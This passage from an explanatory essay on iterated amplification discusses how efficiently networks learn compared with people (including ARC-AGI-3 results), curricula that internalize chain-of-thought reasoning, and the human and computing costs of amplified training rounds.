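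These differences are a few-fold, at least on the games where the programs do well. The programs need extra computation for each moment of play, which may be worthwhile if the data is hard to obtain.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, directly compares networks with people on learning within a context. It introduced 135 turn-based puzzle games played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

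The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent exploring. Thinking between moves is free. About ten members of the public tried each game, once each, and the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model's score on a level is the square of the human number divided by its own:

score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops one very efficient level from making up for many bad ones.

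In *momom2's Shortform* on the LessWrong forum, momom2 fairly objected that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. So the baseline is harder to match than an average person's performance, which makes high scores by models more impressive.

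Those scores rose quickly. At launch in March 2026, the best of four frontier models scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models were still below 1% in the spring. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Some of the later gains came from the test setup. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the company let its model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, but not setups built for the benchmark. ARC Prize then began testing models both ways:

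| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup using the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, the 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% depended on the special setup. The gap between the columns comes largely from differences in how well the model keeps track of what it has already worked out.

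Using its own memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than people did on these games. It took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

Developers may have trained recent models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect that they trained models on tasks like those in the two earlier ARC tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour codes although no one had mentioned them. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful. People also bring experience of other games, so counting only the actions in the new game treats people and models alike.

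A model that learns this quickly in context could be a very good component of an amplified system. Distillation would still have to get what the model worked out into the student's weights, and an action count doesn't show how many examples that takes.

### How much of the gap is left

A ratio of 100,000 compares the language a person encounters in childhood with pretraining, but a round of distillation doesn't repeat pretraining. Premise 2 requires a much narrower comparison, between the number of distinct amplified examples a trained network needs before it can answer new questions directly and the number of slow runs a person needs. Nobody seems to have measured both for the same skill.

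Some gap in weight learning probably remains. Byrnes points out that no existing algorithm could drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and 30 hours of driving practice. The essayist agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a far larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. Two years of continuous driving would be about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the teenager's practice but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life.

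Premise 2 is therefore plausible if it means that networks usually need more distinct examples to learn a new skill in their weights than people need to learn it. We don't know how large the difference is, and it could be small for a skill the network can already carry out slowly. For learning in context, ARC-AGI-3 is a clear case where people no longer have the advantage.

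## Training a network to do in one step what it already does in many

A network comes closest to a person practising a skill when it can already solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and then learns to give the answer without them. Experiments on this have used between 200 and tens of millions of examples. On several tasks, networks learn to do this if they are trained on the steps first, but fail if they are trained only on the answers, even when the problems are the same.

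### Same network, fewer steps

To put internalization in symbols, Tsilivis and colleagues start with a network h with weights θ and a slow procedure P, which can call the network many times but can't change its weights. New weights θ′ internalize the procedure if, for every input x:

h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x)

time to compute h_θ′(x) < time to compute P(h_θ)(x)

For a chain of thought of T tokens, P runs the network T times, appends each new token to the text and keeps only the last one as the answer. The network with the new weights has to produce that last token in a single run. In iterated amplification, P would be the person together with all the copies of the network, and h_θ′ would be the student.

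Ordinary distillation usually goes from one class of models to another, such as from a large network to a small one. The small network may have to learn everything the large one has learned, and may not have the capacity for it. Internalization keeps the same kind of network, as practice keeps the same brain. This makes learning easier, because the network can already do each step of its slow procedure and only has to learn to combine them.

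Agreement on every input is a very strict condition. A looser version compares only the average error on inputs from a chosen distribution and allows a small difference ε. In experiments, networks often met the looser version but failed the strict one.

### Removing the steps one at a time

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the idea of showing a network the steps during training but not having it write them afterwards. It compared this to people who know a concept so well that they go straight to the conclusion. Its method trained one network to predict another's internal states. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They trained a network to write out all the steps, then kept training it while deleting the steps from the training examples a few at a time, starting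 with the first.

A modular counter is an easy example. It adds up a list of numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by n. Suppose n is 7, the counter starts at 0 and the list is 3, 5, 6, 2. The total is first 3, then 8, which leaves 1, then 7, which leaves 0, and finally 2. The network always reads the whole list but writes less of the working at each stage:

| Stage | What the network writes |
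|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 0, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 2 |
| 4 | 2 |

At stage 2, the network has to add 3 and 5 internally before it writes the 1. Each later stage makes it do one more addition internally, so the network never has to change much at once.

Deng and colleagues used this curriculum to teach multiplication to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters. After training on 808,000 examples, it could multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out any steps, and it produced answers about 11 times as fast as a version that wrote them out. When they trained the same model on answers alone, it solved none of the nine-digit problems and only 29% of the four-digit ones.

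The nine-digit chains were typically 246 tokens long. The curriculum deleted 8 tokens per epoch (one pass through the data), so deleting them all took about 31 epochs. In the cost formula, N was 808,000 and R was at least 31. Faster deletion saves training time but can fail. In a test with seven-digit numbers, 16 tokens per epoch was too many. Even when two runs differed only in their random seed, one could solve the task and the other fail. A failed run wastes computing time but not amplified examples, because a developer can start again with the same data.

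In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison. They trained two copies of a tiny transformer from scratch on the same 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. The copy first trained with the intermediate steps got 100% of new problems right after 13 epochs, while the copy trained only on answers got about 1%, and training for 60 epochs or using a much larger network didn't help. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and the successful network was trained on only about 0.1% of them, so it can't have relied on remembered answers the way Logan's participants did in alphabet arithmetic.

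The successful network's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at different positions in the text. Its second layer collects the results needed for each digit of the answer. The network trained on answers alone learned the digits near both ends of the product but failed to learn the middle ones. Bai and colleagues then trained a network without the written steps, using the answers and one extra target, the running sum behind each digit, and it reached 99%.

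Networks can sometimes learn multiplication without any such signal. Deng and colleagues mention a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy on four-digit problems after training on answers alone. They also mention a GPT-2 Small that learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits when its training data mixed easier problems with harder ones.

### Which counters were hard

Tsilivis and colleagues ran the curriculum on counters with lists of 15, 20 and 25 numbers. They used 30 random seeds for each setting and, in the main experiments, a four-layer network. They also tried a task in which each input reorders three objects and the network has to give the final order. They counted a run as successful if the network got more than 95% of new lists right. In practice, the network in each run either solved the task or did no better than chance.

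The network failed when trained on answers alone and succeeded when trained with all the steps, but it then had to write out the steps every time. The curriculum often worked, though not reliably. In one comparison, on counters with n = 3, 5 and 7, about a third of runs succeeded when the curriculum removed steps from the beginning, and none did when it removed them from the end.

Each counter run used 50,000 updates with 128 new lists per update, or 6.4 million examples. For lists of 25 numbers, that is 256,000 examples per stage. The runs on reordering objects used 25.6 million. These totals were set in advance, and fewer examples might have been enough. A computer can generate unlimited lists, so there was no need to reuse examples or find the smallest number that works.

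Four layers were enough for a list of 25 numbers, and on some tasks one layer was enough. A network that did its hidden steps one after another, with one step per layer, would need about 25. For the same number of parameters, wider networks, which compute more in parallel in each layer, generally did better than deeper ones, and networks with 25 layers did poorly. So the trained network probably computes the answer in a more parallel way instead of running the old steps internally. This differs from Anderson's account of human practice, in which consecutive steps merge.

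Counters with a prime n were harder to internalize. Runs with n = 11 and n = 13 succeeded less often than runs with 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest this is because a network can replace some large counters with smaller ones. For n = 15, it can keep one counter for 3 and another for 5, because a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15. They proved that a transformer can do this with a width proportional to the sum of n's prime-power factors, which is 3 + 5 = 8 for 15 but 13 for 13. They conjecture that these smaller solutions also take fewer examples to learn. This doesn't explain why 16 was easier than 13, because 16 is itself a prime power and can't be split this way.

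All these counters take the same number of steps when the network writes them out, so the number of steps a task takes the slow system is a poor guide to how hard it will be for the student to learn.

### Why seeing the steps can matter so much

The clearest theoretical results are about a problem called parity. Each example is a string of d bits, and k of the positions are special. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the special bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the string is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the special positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer is 1, because all three of those bits are 1 and three is odd. The network has to work out from examples which positions are special.

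Answers alone give almost no guidance in finding the special positions. A guess that is wrong about even one position gives the right answer for exactly half of all strings, no better than tossing a coin, so a nearly correct guess scores the same as a completely wrong one. With 12 special positions out of 25, there are 5,200,300 possible sets to guess from.

The obstacle is computation, not a lack of information. If the answers contain no errors, a programmer could find the special positions from little more than 25 examples by solving a system of linear equations. Networks instead learn by gradient descent, making many small changes to their weights that reduce the error. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that this kind of training, with limited numerical precision and no intermediate steps, stays close to chance on parity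 for long strings unless the number of examples or updates grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length.

Suppose each example also lists the running parities: the first special bit, then the parity of the first two, and so on. For the string above, these are 1, 0, 1. The first parity always equals the bit at the first special position, so the network can find that position by comparing the parity with each bit of the string. Each later parity reveals one more position. For 12 positions out of 25, this takes at most 300 comparisons, instead of a search through 5 million sets.

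Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified transformer could learn parity from written intermediate steps in a single update. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) found that transformers trained with such steps needed exponentially fewer examples than those trained without them. The networks trained with steps still had to write them out when they answered.

Two proofs from 2026 show that training can then remove the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) arrange the steps as a tree that combines the special bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Their curriculum removes one level of the tree per stage, so 16 special bits take 4 stages. The number of examples per stage has to grow slightly faster than the square of the string's length. In a test with strings of 30 bits, 16 of them special,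 the network reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps. Tsilivis and colleagues remove one step at a time. In their proof, the number of examples per stage grows roughly as d³, and the final network is right on every possible string.

Both proofs give the network a lot of help. In Tsilivis and colleagues' version, a fixed part of the network can already tell odd from even. Huang and colleagues assign each layer to one level of the tree in advance. The proofs show that the curriculum can work, but not that it works reliably in an ordinary network.

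Tsilivis and colleagues also tried a more ordinary network on strings of 25 bits, with 12 special positions and 10% of the answers deliberately wrong. Trained on the strings alone, the network failed even after 38.4 million examples, more than the roughly 33.6 million possible strings. It succeeded with the same number of examples when it was given the running parities as extra inputs and these were gradually removed during training.

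### What the student gets to see

Since people practising a skill go through the steps and basic amplified examples leave them out, comparing the two makes networks look worse at learning than they would be with the same information. Where researchers have trained networks both ways on the same number of examples, the difference is often very large:

| Task | Experiment | Examples | Answers only | Steps first, then removed |
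|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | Bai and colleagues | 80,800 | about 1% | 100% |
| Nine-digit multiplication | Deng and colleagues | 808,000 | 0% | 99% |
| School maths problems, with the model Mistral 7B | Deng and colleagues | 378,000 | 38% | 51% |
| Counters | Tsilivis and colleagues | 6.4 million | failed | often succeeded |
| Parity of 12 bits out of 25 | Tsilivis and colleagues | 38.4 million | failed | succeeded |

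Seeing the steps can also help a learner that doesn't use gradient descent. *CoT Information* (2025) simulated learners that pick a rule consistent with their examples. Those that saw the steps needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples to reach the same accuracy on final answers. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares training on the steps to watching an expert work, including the false starts and abandoned approaches.

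An amplified system has to produce the steps anyway, so recording them adds almost nothing to c. If a hundredfold reduction in examples carried over to a round that would otherwise need 50,000 examples at $100 each, the data would cost $50,000 instead of $5 million. Whether it would carry over is very uncertain, because the steps in these experiments are short and follow the same pattern in every problem. The subquestions about a transit system are in ordinary English, and a person might split the next question quite differently.

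Easier problems may partly replace intermediate steps in training. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch, on answers alone. The problems were chains of one to five small sums, such as a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a. About 200,000 training problems had two or more steps. The network solved every new five-step problem, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although no training problem had more than five steps. The one-step and two-step problems probably helped, much as easier multiplications helped GPT-2 Small. Amplification automatically produces easier problems like these, since every subquestion comes with an answer.

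### Harder problems

Some tasks need very few examples. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words. The model got 30% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. Yu and colleagues had it rephrase and answer each of 200 training questions eight times, then trained it to give the majority answers directly. It then got 98% right, or 87.5% when trained without the majority vote. Two hundred questions is within the human range, but producing the majority answers took 1,600 runs of the slower method.

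In another of their tasks, which closely resembles amplification, the model had to judge which of two answers to a question was better. In the slow version, it listed criteria, scored the answers on each one separately and combined the scores. Yu and colleagues started with 19,672 examples and discarded those where swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict. On new examples, the trained model agreed with human judges 58.4% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the slow method and 32% for the model before training. The trained model wrote 4 tokens per verdict instead of about 2,100.

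The same approach failed on school maths problems. After training on 7,461 questions and answers, the model got about 7% right when answering directly, no better than before, compared with 53% when it wrote out the steps. Only about 57% of the training answers were correct, which may have contributed to the failure.

Deng and colleagues did better on the same kind of problem by removing steps gradually, with 378,000 examples. Mistral 7B reached 51%, compared with 68% when it wrote out the steps. Phi-3, a model about half its size, did better with written steps, at 74%, but reached only 31% without them, compared with 28% when it trained on answers alone. Evidently, a network that does well with written steps won't necessarily learn to do without them. Similarly, most people could practise long multiplication for years and still not be able to multiply two four-digit numbers at a glance.

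### Shortcuts that fail on new inputs

A network can also learn to give quick answers that are right only on familiar kinds of problem. Lin and colleagues' network did so well because the equations always came in the order needed to solve them. When the researchers shuffled the equations in the training data, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%.

The network made far more errors when equations subtracted a letter. Given a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, a network can ignore the letters and combine the numbers to get 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This shortcut fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the network needs the value of a before it can subtract it. On shuffled five-step problems, the network got 90% right when no equation subtracted a letter and 2% right when four did. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, fell from nearly 100% to about 30% on similar three-step problems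 when it had to answer without writing steps.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw a related problem in their counting networks. They trained the networks on lists in which every number was equally common, then tested them on lists with more large numbers. Networks that wrote out the steps did almost as well as before. Internalized networks failed far more often, which a developer who tested only on familiar lists would not have noticed. In the runs tracked stage by stage, accuracy on the unfamiliar lists fell as the curriculum removed more steps.

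Automatized human skills can fail in a similar way, as they did when Rickard rearranged problems people had practised, but those people could still go back to calculating. A network that goes through the curriculum may lose the slow procedure as it learns the fast one. Tsilivis and colleagues tried mixing long and short chains throughout training, with a token in each example to indicate how long the answer should be. The network learned both to answer directly and to write out every step, and it handled unfamiliar lists better when it wrote out the steps. In iterated amplification, a developer could get a similar safeguard by keeping the old network and running the slow system again on unfamiliar questions, but it would be difficult to recognize which questions are unfamiliar.

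## What an amplified example costs and what a round costs

Under premises 3 and 4, each amplified example takes a lot of human or computing time to produce, and that time is needed again every round. How well the premises hold up depends on which kind of time is meant. The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification used a program in place of the person and called it at most 24,000 times per task. Generating the amplified answers took about as much computing as training on them. Those were toy problems, and harder questions would probably take far more human time. Computing time grows with the number of calls behind each answer.

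### Five puzzles and a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on five kinds of puzzle. Each puzzle has a context, which is a list of facts such as the links between points on a map. The student answers questions about this context. A hand-written program called the decomposer split the questions in place of a person.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the decomposer |
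|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by way of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where is item x after k repeats of the same shuffle? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-bit strings matching 0\*\*1\*\*? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains point x? | 20,000 |
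| Shortest path | How many one-way links lie between s and t? | 24,000 |

In the shuffling task, the context gives one shuffle of up to 64 items. To find where item x is after that shuffle is applied five times, the decomposer queries the student for x's position after two. It then queries the student for where an item in that position goes after two more, and looks up the last move in the context.

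At first the student answers at random. The decomposer can still work out two or three shuffles by looking up facts, and the student learns those answers. With the student's help, the decomposer can then answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and after two more steps, up to 63. Each amplified answer uses only one level of splitting, so an answer about 63 shuffles takes about as much work as one about seven.

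Four processes run at the same time:

1. The decomposer and the student answer some questions together, and the system records every subquestion and every combined answer.
2. The human predictor trains on those records.
3. The human predictor and the student answer many more questions together.
4. The student trains on the question-and-answer pairs from the third process.

The decomposer takes part only in the first process. All four processes run continuously, so there are no separate rounds, and the student learns from a team that keeps improving. For stability, the third process calls an average of the student's recent versions instead of the newest one. The puzzles get one size bigger whenever the student gets 85% of its training answers right.

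The students learned all five tasks almost as quickly as networks trained on correct answers. They needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Each amplified answer took 3 to 10 calls to the student and as many to the human predictor. The student then trained on each question and its amplified answer about ten times, so generating the pair took about as long as training on it. A second machine generated the data in parallel, so the extra computation didn't increase the wall-clock training time.

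The students trained on a similar amount of data to direct training, which took tens of millions of correct answers. A training run had 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts each, and by the end each context came with 64 or 128 questions. At that final rate, a student would process between 320 million and 1.3 billion questions, or roughly 30 to 130 million different pairs if each was used ten times. The true number is lower, because the early puzzles were smaller and came with fewer questions. Even so, there must have been hundreds or thousands of amplified answers for every call to the decomposer.

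Sharing contexts made training about ten times as fast. Most of the work in answering these questions is understanding the context, so the network processed each context once and reused the result for every question and subquestion about it. A transit student could likewise read a hundred-page design document once and then answer many questions about it. The speedup would be much smaller if every question in a round came with a different document.

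We can learn little about human labour from these experiments, because one fixed rule splits every shuffling question and a predictor can learn it from 7,000 calls. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, because imitating a person might take a high-quality language model. They still expected the human predictor to take fewer resources to train than the other network, because splitting a question and combining the answers is easier than answering it without help. That is reasonable, but a task that is easier to do isn't always easier to imitate. For example, two careful people could split and settle the transit question quite differently.

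### Human time and machine time

With a human predictor, human time depends on how many decisions are needed to train the predictor, while machine time depends on how many answers are needed to train the student. Suppose a student needs a million amplified examples. Without a predictor, a person who spends one minute on each would work about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years full-time. If 24,000 one-minute decisions are enough to train a predictor, the person works 400 hours, or about ten weeks. A student that needs ten million examples takes ten times as much computing but no more of the person's time.

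An older project at OpenAI measured the labour of real people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize novels. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People either wrote a sample summary for a single step or chose the better of two that the model had written. The model supplied the lower-level summaries that each step needed, because having people write them would have been too expensive.

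The project recorded how long each kind of work took:

| Work | Average time |
|---|---|
| Read one passage and write a summary of it | 6.5 minutes |
| Compare two summaries of a passage, in sets of three comparisons | about 2 minutes |
| Read a whole book and write a summary of it | over 13 hours |

Summarizing a whole book took a person more than 50 times as long as completing one step. The project's labour, at most roughly 26,000 hours, was enough for about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, but would have produced no more than 2,000 summaries of whole books.

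A fiftyfold saving per label may not mean a fiftyfold saving per round, because the model might have needed fewer whole-book summaries than step-level ones. Wu and colleagues thought training on whole books would have been harder still and probably infeasible, but they didn't try it. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 for quality, as some human-written summaries did, but the model's average score was well below the human average.

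They also had something like a human predictor. A second network learned from the comparisons which summary people would prefer. The summarizing model then practised against those predictions, making 150,000 attempts in most training runs, none of which a person had to read. The toy puzzles had the same separation, but here the second network imitated people's choices between finished answers. It didn't have to learn how to split a book, because the program always did that the same way.

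### When the person has to come back

A human predictor is reliable only in situations like those in its training data, and those situations change as the student's subanswers change. This is why Christiano and colleagues kept updating the predictor throughout training. In their puzzles, the subanswers became more accurate but kept the same form. A student trained on transit questions, however, might at first give one figure for the cost of a tram line and later give a range, with reasons to doubt the lower end. If the predictor was trained on how the person handles single figures, its data contains no examples of the person weighing a range, so the person has to provide new demonstrations.

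The book summaries had this problem at every level above the passages. After each round of training, the model's new summaries became the input for the next level up, and they differed from the summaries it had trained on there. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the damage systematically, but they found that further training on passages generally improved the summaries one level higher, so the benefit of better input seems to have outweighed the harm from its being unfamiliar.

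Human labour improved the models less at the higher levels. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and one summary of those passages did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. The last large model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. If so, asking people to judge higher-level summaries before the lower levels work well wastes some of their time. However, the project kept all its old labels and trained on them again in later rounds, so it never had to collect the whole set again.

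The same drift occurs in theorem proving. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a prover repairs its own failed proofs, and the kinds of failure change once it starts doing so. The paper therefore trains the prover on successful repairs of its own recent failures. This takes only machine time, because software can check a proof. When only a person can judge an answer, the drift could mean more human work in every round.

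How much more depends on whether the person has to supply a fixed number of new demonstrations or handle a fixed share of the questions. If the person makes 24,000 new one-minute decisions in each of six rounds, that takes 2,400 hours, however many examples the student needs. If the predictor has to pass 1% of its questions to the person, at ten minutes each, six rounds of a million examples take 10,000 hours, and six rounds of ten million take 100,000. Human time then grows with N instead of being separate from it. This seems most likely when each question is unusual in its own way, as policy questions often are.

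### Generating an example against training on it

A rough formula gives the machine's share of the expense. A forward pass is one run of a network over a text, and its cost serves as the unit. A training pass takes about three units, because the network also has to work out how to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Let K be the number of calls behind one amplified example and R the number of times the student trains on it. If all the texts are equally long, then

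generation cost / training cost = K / (3R)

With 10 calls per example and 10 uses, the ratio is 10/30, so generating the examples adds a third to the computing needed for training, and premise 3 is wrong about computing time. With 1,000 calls and 10 uses, the ratio is about 33, and nearly all the computing goes into generation. The student would have to use each example about 333 times before training took as much computing as generation, and it might not learn anything from the later passes.

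The 2018 experiments provide a check on the formula. K was between 6 and 20, counting calls to both the student and the human predictor, and R was about 10, so the formula gives a ratio between 0.2 and 0.7. The reported ratio was about 1, which is close enough for an estimate of this kind. The formula's result may be low because a network writes an answer one token at a time, which tends to use chips less efficiently than training does.

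Texts of unequal length can change the result much more. If each call writes out long reasoning but the student trains only on a short answer, the ratio must be multiplied by how many times longer the call is. With K and R both at 10 and calls 20 times as long as the training text, it rises from 1/3 to almost 7. The ratio also grows with the size of the network being called, since a call to a network 30 times as large as the student takes about 30 times as much compute.

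### Rounds with language models

More recent systems have trained for several rounds on their own output, checked automatically instead of by a person. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 747,000 maths problems with known final answers. A search built solutions step by step, tried several candidates for each step and favoured steps that often led to the right answer. The student, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the two best correct solutions to each problem. Before the first round, it scored 58.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

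| Round | Size of the network generating solutions | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Chip-days for generation | Student's MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 billion | 8 | 60% | about 1,120 | 69.6% |
| 2 | 7 billion | 16 | 67% | 180 | 73.6% |
| 3 | 7 billion | 16 | 78% | 180 | 75.8% |
| 4 | 7 billion | 16, then up to 128 | 90% | 420 | 78.4% |

The chip-days are the number of graphics chips multiplied by the days they ran. The first round took about 2 chip-minutes per problem and the second about 21 chip-seconds, even though the second made twice as many attempts. The drop in computation was larger than these times suggest, because the first round ran on newer and faster chips. From the second round on, the search could call the student instead of a network more than 30 times its size. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, generating the data for all four rounds would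 cost about $91,000, or 12 cents per problem. That is close to the low end of the range in which data makes up a very small part of the cost of training a large model.

The fourth round took even more compute because it targeted problems that earlier rounds had failed to solve. Problems still unsolved after 16 attempts got another 64, and then up to 128. Guan and colleagues stopped there because they checked 20 of the remaining problems by hand and found that 19 had wrong answers in the answer key, so more searching would have been a waste.

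Premise 4 describes *rStar-Math* well. Each round generated new solutions to the whole set of problems and retrained the student from the original model, because that worked better than continuing from the previous student. On MATH, the first round added almost 11 points and the next three added 4, 2.2 and 2.6. *OptProver* (2026) reports the same pattern for a theorem prover, with the largest gain in the first round. But gains don't always shrink in later rounds. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the *rStar-Math* student solved none before training and then 1, 3, 5 and 8 after successive rounds.

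Guan and colleagues also used the fourth round's solutions to train three other models, and one of them, Phi3-mini, rose from 41.4% to 68% on MATH. Training four students on one set of amplified examples cuts the cost of the data per student to a quarter.

In a smaller system from July 2026, each example took less work to produce as the student improved. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video game projects from short descriptions. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 8 candidates for each of 111 training tasks, or 888 per round. The filter kept a project if it had enough files and the game engine could launch it without an error.

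| Round | Projects kept out of 888 | Attempts per kept project | Clean launches on new kinds of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | – | – | 8.8% |
| 1 | 67 | 13.3 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 123 | 7.2 | 30.9% |
| 3 | 186 | 4.8 | 42.2% |

By the third round, each kept project took about a third as many attempts as in the first. The number of tasks with at least one working project rose from 48 to 101 of the 111, so the model was also succeeding at tasks it had failed in the first round. Launching without errors is a weak test of a game, but the share of projects that both launched and matched their description also rose, from 5% to about 14%.

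The quality of the check mattered more than the number of examples. With a lenient filter that let through almost everything, 54 of the 67 projects used for training were broken, and the student launched no more games than before. With the strict filter, 8 projects were enough for a small improvement. The cost of an amplified example, c, therefore has to include a reliable check. It could be much higher for tasks that only an expert can check, since an expert might take a day to read a transit plan, while a game engine can reject a broken project in one run.

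Acceptance rates are higher in some other systems. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications for programs, accepted 4,960 of 12,225 runs over three rounds, or about 41%. Each run could include up to 8 repair attempts, and up to 16 in the last round. An accepted run may therefore have taken many calls, so counting only runs would underestimate K.

### Better answers or more answers

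A student that can learn from the team's answers could presumably learn from a person's answers too, so a developer could skip amplification and pay people for more answers. This would be simpler, and the method doesn't rule it out.

A developer can improve a student by training it on more answers or on better ones. The usual argument is that each method gets more expensive the more the developer relies on it alone, so alternating between them should be cheaper. This works only if the team's answers are better than the student's own.

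Some evidence suggests that better answers help even when their number stays the same. Zhou and colleagues replaced the 67 projects from the first round with 67 from a later version of the model, and clean launches rose from 13.6% to 22.4%. In *rStar-Math*, student models trained on two solutions per problem scored 72.4% on MATH when the solutions were random samples and 78.4% when they came from the search. Guan and colleagues also cite OpenMathInstruct-2, a maths dataset where eight times as much data added only 3.9% on the same test. None of these experiments compared amplified answers with human ones at the same price, so they support the reply but don't settle it.

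Amplification can also supply more answers, which matters when questions take people too long. Nobody could collect 10,000 human proofs as difficult as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. But people can write thousands of answers to exam questions, and a network trained on those can help with problems that would otherwise take an hour. The next network can help with problems that would take a day. The questions get harder at each step, but a person still spends about an hour on each one. This works only if the hard questions can be split into easier ones, which is far from certain for a proof like that of Fermat's Last Theorem.

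### When the rounds pay for themselves

Running the slow team on every question also takes a lot of resources, so the resources used for distillation should be weighed against the calls it saves. If a question splits into 5 parts, and each part splits into 5 again, for 6 levels, answering it without distillation takes 5⁶ = 15,625 calls at the bottom level.

Six rounds can train a student to answer the question in one call. In each round the team splits questions once and makes 5 calls to the latest student, which has already learned the level below. If each round uses a million examples and the student trains on each of them 10 times, the total cost in call-equivalents is

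6 × 1,000,000 × (5 + 3 × 10) = 210 million

Each question after that saves 15,624 calls, so the rounds break even after about 13,400 questions. Generation accounts for only 30 million of the 210 million. Counting the calls that combine the subanswers, in both the tree and the training data, lowers the break-even point to about 11,100 questions.

The depth of the tree makes an enormous difference:

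| Levels | Calls per question without distillation | Cost of all rounds | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 105 million | about 847,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 210 million | about 13,400 |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 315 million | about 160 |

Each extra level multiplies the slow tree's computation by 5 but adds only one round. Repeating the computation every round, as premise 4 describes, is therefore how the method avoids a much larger one. A developer who skipped the first five rounds and generated a million six-level answers with the original network would need 15.6 billion calls, about 75 times the computation of all six rounds.

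The result depends heavily on the assumption of a million examples per round. At 100 million, the six-level student would have to answer 1.3 million questions before it saved as much work as its training took. More examples might be needed to stop errors from building up, because a student is generally less accurate than the team it imitates. If the student gets 99% of subquestions right and an answer needs all five subanswers to be correct, the team gets about 95% right, and the next student learns from those answers.

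The calculation also assumes that the trained student's single call is no longer than a call at the bottom of the tree. This is roughly true for a short question with a complicated answer, but not for summarizing a book. Reading the book once takes about 200 calls on 600-token passages, and a student that summarized it in one call would still have to read all of it. Wu and colleagues therefore didn't expect distillation to save much computing, and left distillation out.

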